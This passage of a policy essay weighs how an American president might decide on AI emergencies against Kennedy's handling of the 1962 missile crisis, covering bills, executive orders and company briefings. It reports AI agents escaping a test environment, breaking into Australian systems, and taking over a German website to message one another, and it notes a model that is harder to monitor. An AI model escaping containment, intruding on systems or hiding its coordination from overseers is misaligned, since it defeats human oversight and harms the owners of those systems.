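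AI companies seem to be closer to these decisions than most legislators are. In August the White House was working out safety measures with them, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many of the details were confidential. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

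In late September Trump hosted the heads of AI companies and said that they had signed a voluntary accord. Fortune wrote that the companies would effectively police themselves under it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the policy of working with the companies instead of regulating them. These companies have a commercial interest in whether the government delays their next models. Kennedy also asked private citizens for advice, but Acheson and Lovett had no obvious commercial interest in whether he chose a blockade or an air strike.

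### What Congress has authorised beforehand

Congress has not passed a general law on how the government should handle a dangerous AI model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
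- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That would make them clearer than the Cuba Resolution, the closest thing Kennedy had to advance authorisation, which declared an aim without saying who could use force to achieve it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have instead proposed a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. A ban would settle in advance whether to allow superintelligence, so no president would have to decide that in a hurry, but somebody would still have to judge whether a particular system fell under the ban.

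Even a quick vote might come too late if the shortest forecasts are right. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress had passed the bill in early December 2026, those measures would have started in about June 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best AI researchers.

Meanwhile the administration has used the powers it already has. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that led the AI company Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its GPT-5.6 models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports both cases, along with the industry's complaints about improvised policy. The cases show that the executive can act quickly without a new law. But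 export controls are a general power over technology going abroad, and a request works only if the company agrees.

Niall Ferguson notes that Trump also signed an order on 2 June asking some companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary review 30 days before release. A company that refuses would presumably break no law, so the order is a weak guarantee in an emergency.

Congress was away in October 1962, and the Senate was in recess when news broke on 4 September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and used it as a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the recess ran until 14 September. Later that month, some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay another recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.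 The administration's preference for voluntary agreements and the competing bills, which members were still revising in December, are bigger obstacles than the calendar.

### How early congressional leaders hear

The clearest public examples of briefings for members of Congress come from the companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, planned to brief the administration and lawmakers on the company's next models, including how they would affect work. Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, were also due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, days after an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*). The articles reporting these plans appeared before the meetings, so they don't show what anyone said.

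These plans compare well with Kennedy's briefing in one way, because lawmakers were to hear about some models before the public could use them. But a company's briefing is a poor substitute for one from the president. Altman could describe what a model did in OpenAI's tests, but not what the government knew about foreign rivals or intended to do. He was also visiting while officials were still writing the rules for reviewing OpenAI's products, and the company wanted a process that would let it release its leading models. On 22 October 1962 McCone also gave congressional leaders an account that suited Kennedy, but Kennedy was there to answer for the policy himself.

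There is no clear public record of Trump calling together the leaders of both parties to ask their advice on a new AI model before deciding what to do about it. Classified briefings may well have taken place, but only those present would know whether the decision was still open.

A planned release usually leaves time to consult. The 30 days in the June order are five times as long as Kennedy's private deliberations, and a company knows it is training a large model long before it submits the model for review. Consulting about an accident is harder, because nobody can schedule a briefing about an unexpected escape. Even so, in the cases known so far, there were weeks in which somebody could have told Congress.

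### Where the comparison fails

Kennedy controlled the aircraft, the photographs and the timing of the news. In the Australian case, by contrast, OpenAI's agents broke in during June, the company discovered the breach in August, and it told the government in September. OpenAI officials had known about the German incident for weeks before the press reported it. A government cannot decide quickly, with or without its legislature, if the company responsible does not know what happened or has not disclosed it. Detection and disclosure were the slowest stages in these cases, and changing the size of the president's circle would not have sped them up.

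The facts may also be harder to establish. In 1962 analysts could measure a trailer and match it to missiles they had seen in a Moscow parade. They missed the tactical warheads and most of the Soviet troops, but none of Kennedy's advisers doubted that the missiles were there or who had sent them. Evidence of an AI model's abilities depends on which tests people run and how well the model performs in them. Irwin reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models. After a hack, investigators may have the computer records and still not know the motive. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Siobhan Kennedy that the danger lay in not knowing whether a model had malfunctioned or a government had acted deliberately.

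Beliefs about a rival's progress can be wrong too. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that Americans who fear losing the race if they slow down have misread China's capabilities. The missile gap was the mistaken belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. It would also be easy to underestimate China. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones, and the surprise set off a fall in technology shares.

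With AI, a president may face several decisions and several opponents. Kennedy had to decide how to respond to one deployment, and Khrushchev could order all the missiles home. Niall Ferguson describes two simultaneous AI races, one between the United States and China and another between a handful of companies. Each new model requires another decision about whether to release it, and an agreement with Beijing would not bind a criminal who had copied the software. American aircraft photographed the missiles leaving Cuba, but nobody could photograph the software being removed from every computer.

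In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies in general are misdirecting AI policy. That is a fair warning against treating 1962 as a plan to follow. The comparison is safer when limited to how pressure affects people making decisions, because people have changed much less than the technology.

### For and against a small, fast circle

Some AI emergencies could require action before a president can reach more than a few people. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital computers, officials might have only minutes to order a company to shut it down. The security writer Naveen Krishnan, whom Niall Ferguson quotes, argues that attackers who use AI need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to find and repair them all. Waiting until everyone felt consulted could do more harm than an imperfect order.

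Secrecy can matter as much as speed. When an AI model finds a flaw in widely used software, each additional person told before the fix is ready could leak it to an attacker. Kennedy faced a similar problem while an air strike was still possible. This risk justifies limiting the technical details to a few people for a few days, but those people could include the senior members of both parties on the relevant congressional committees.

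The 1962 crisis is evidence against leaving decisions to a group that is both small and rushed. Kennedy's advisers were at first no more cautious than the senators, and they reached a better policy because they had time to criticise one another's plans. A group that met for only fourteen hours would have been as secretive as the ExComm in its early days, but without most of the debate. It would also rely heavily on whoever supplied the facts. In 1962 that was the CIA, which answered to the president, but in an AI crisis it could be the company whose product had caused the trouble.

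Secrecy could also last much longer with AI. Kennedy had to reveal the missiles within a week to announce the blockade. A government could keep a powerful model for its own use, or let a company go on training one, without ever making the decision public. Congress might then hear of it years later, as it did with the promise to remove the Jupiters. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI among the main dangers of rapid progress, and a president's small circle could include those people.

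There is therefore a strong case for a small circle in the first hours of stopping an attack, but a weak one for decisions about whether to build, release or keep a model, because companies plan those over months. Regular briefings beforehand would help with both. Six minutes is too short to explain a new technology to Congress's leaders, but a president could use that time to ask one specific question of a senator who already understood the subject.
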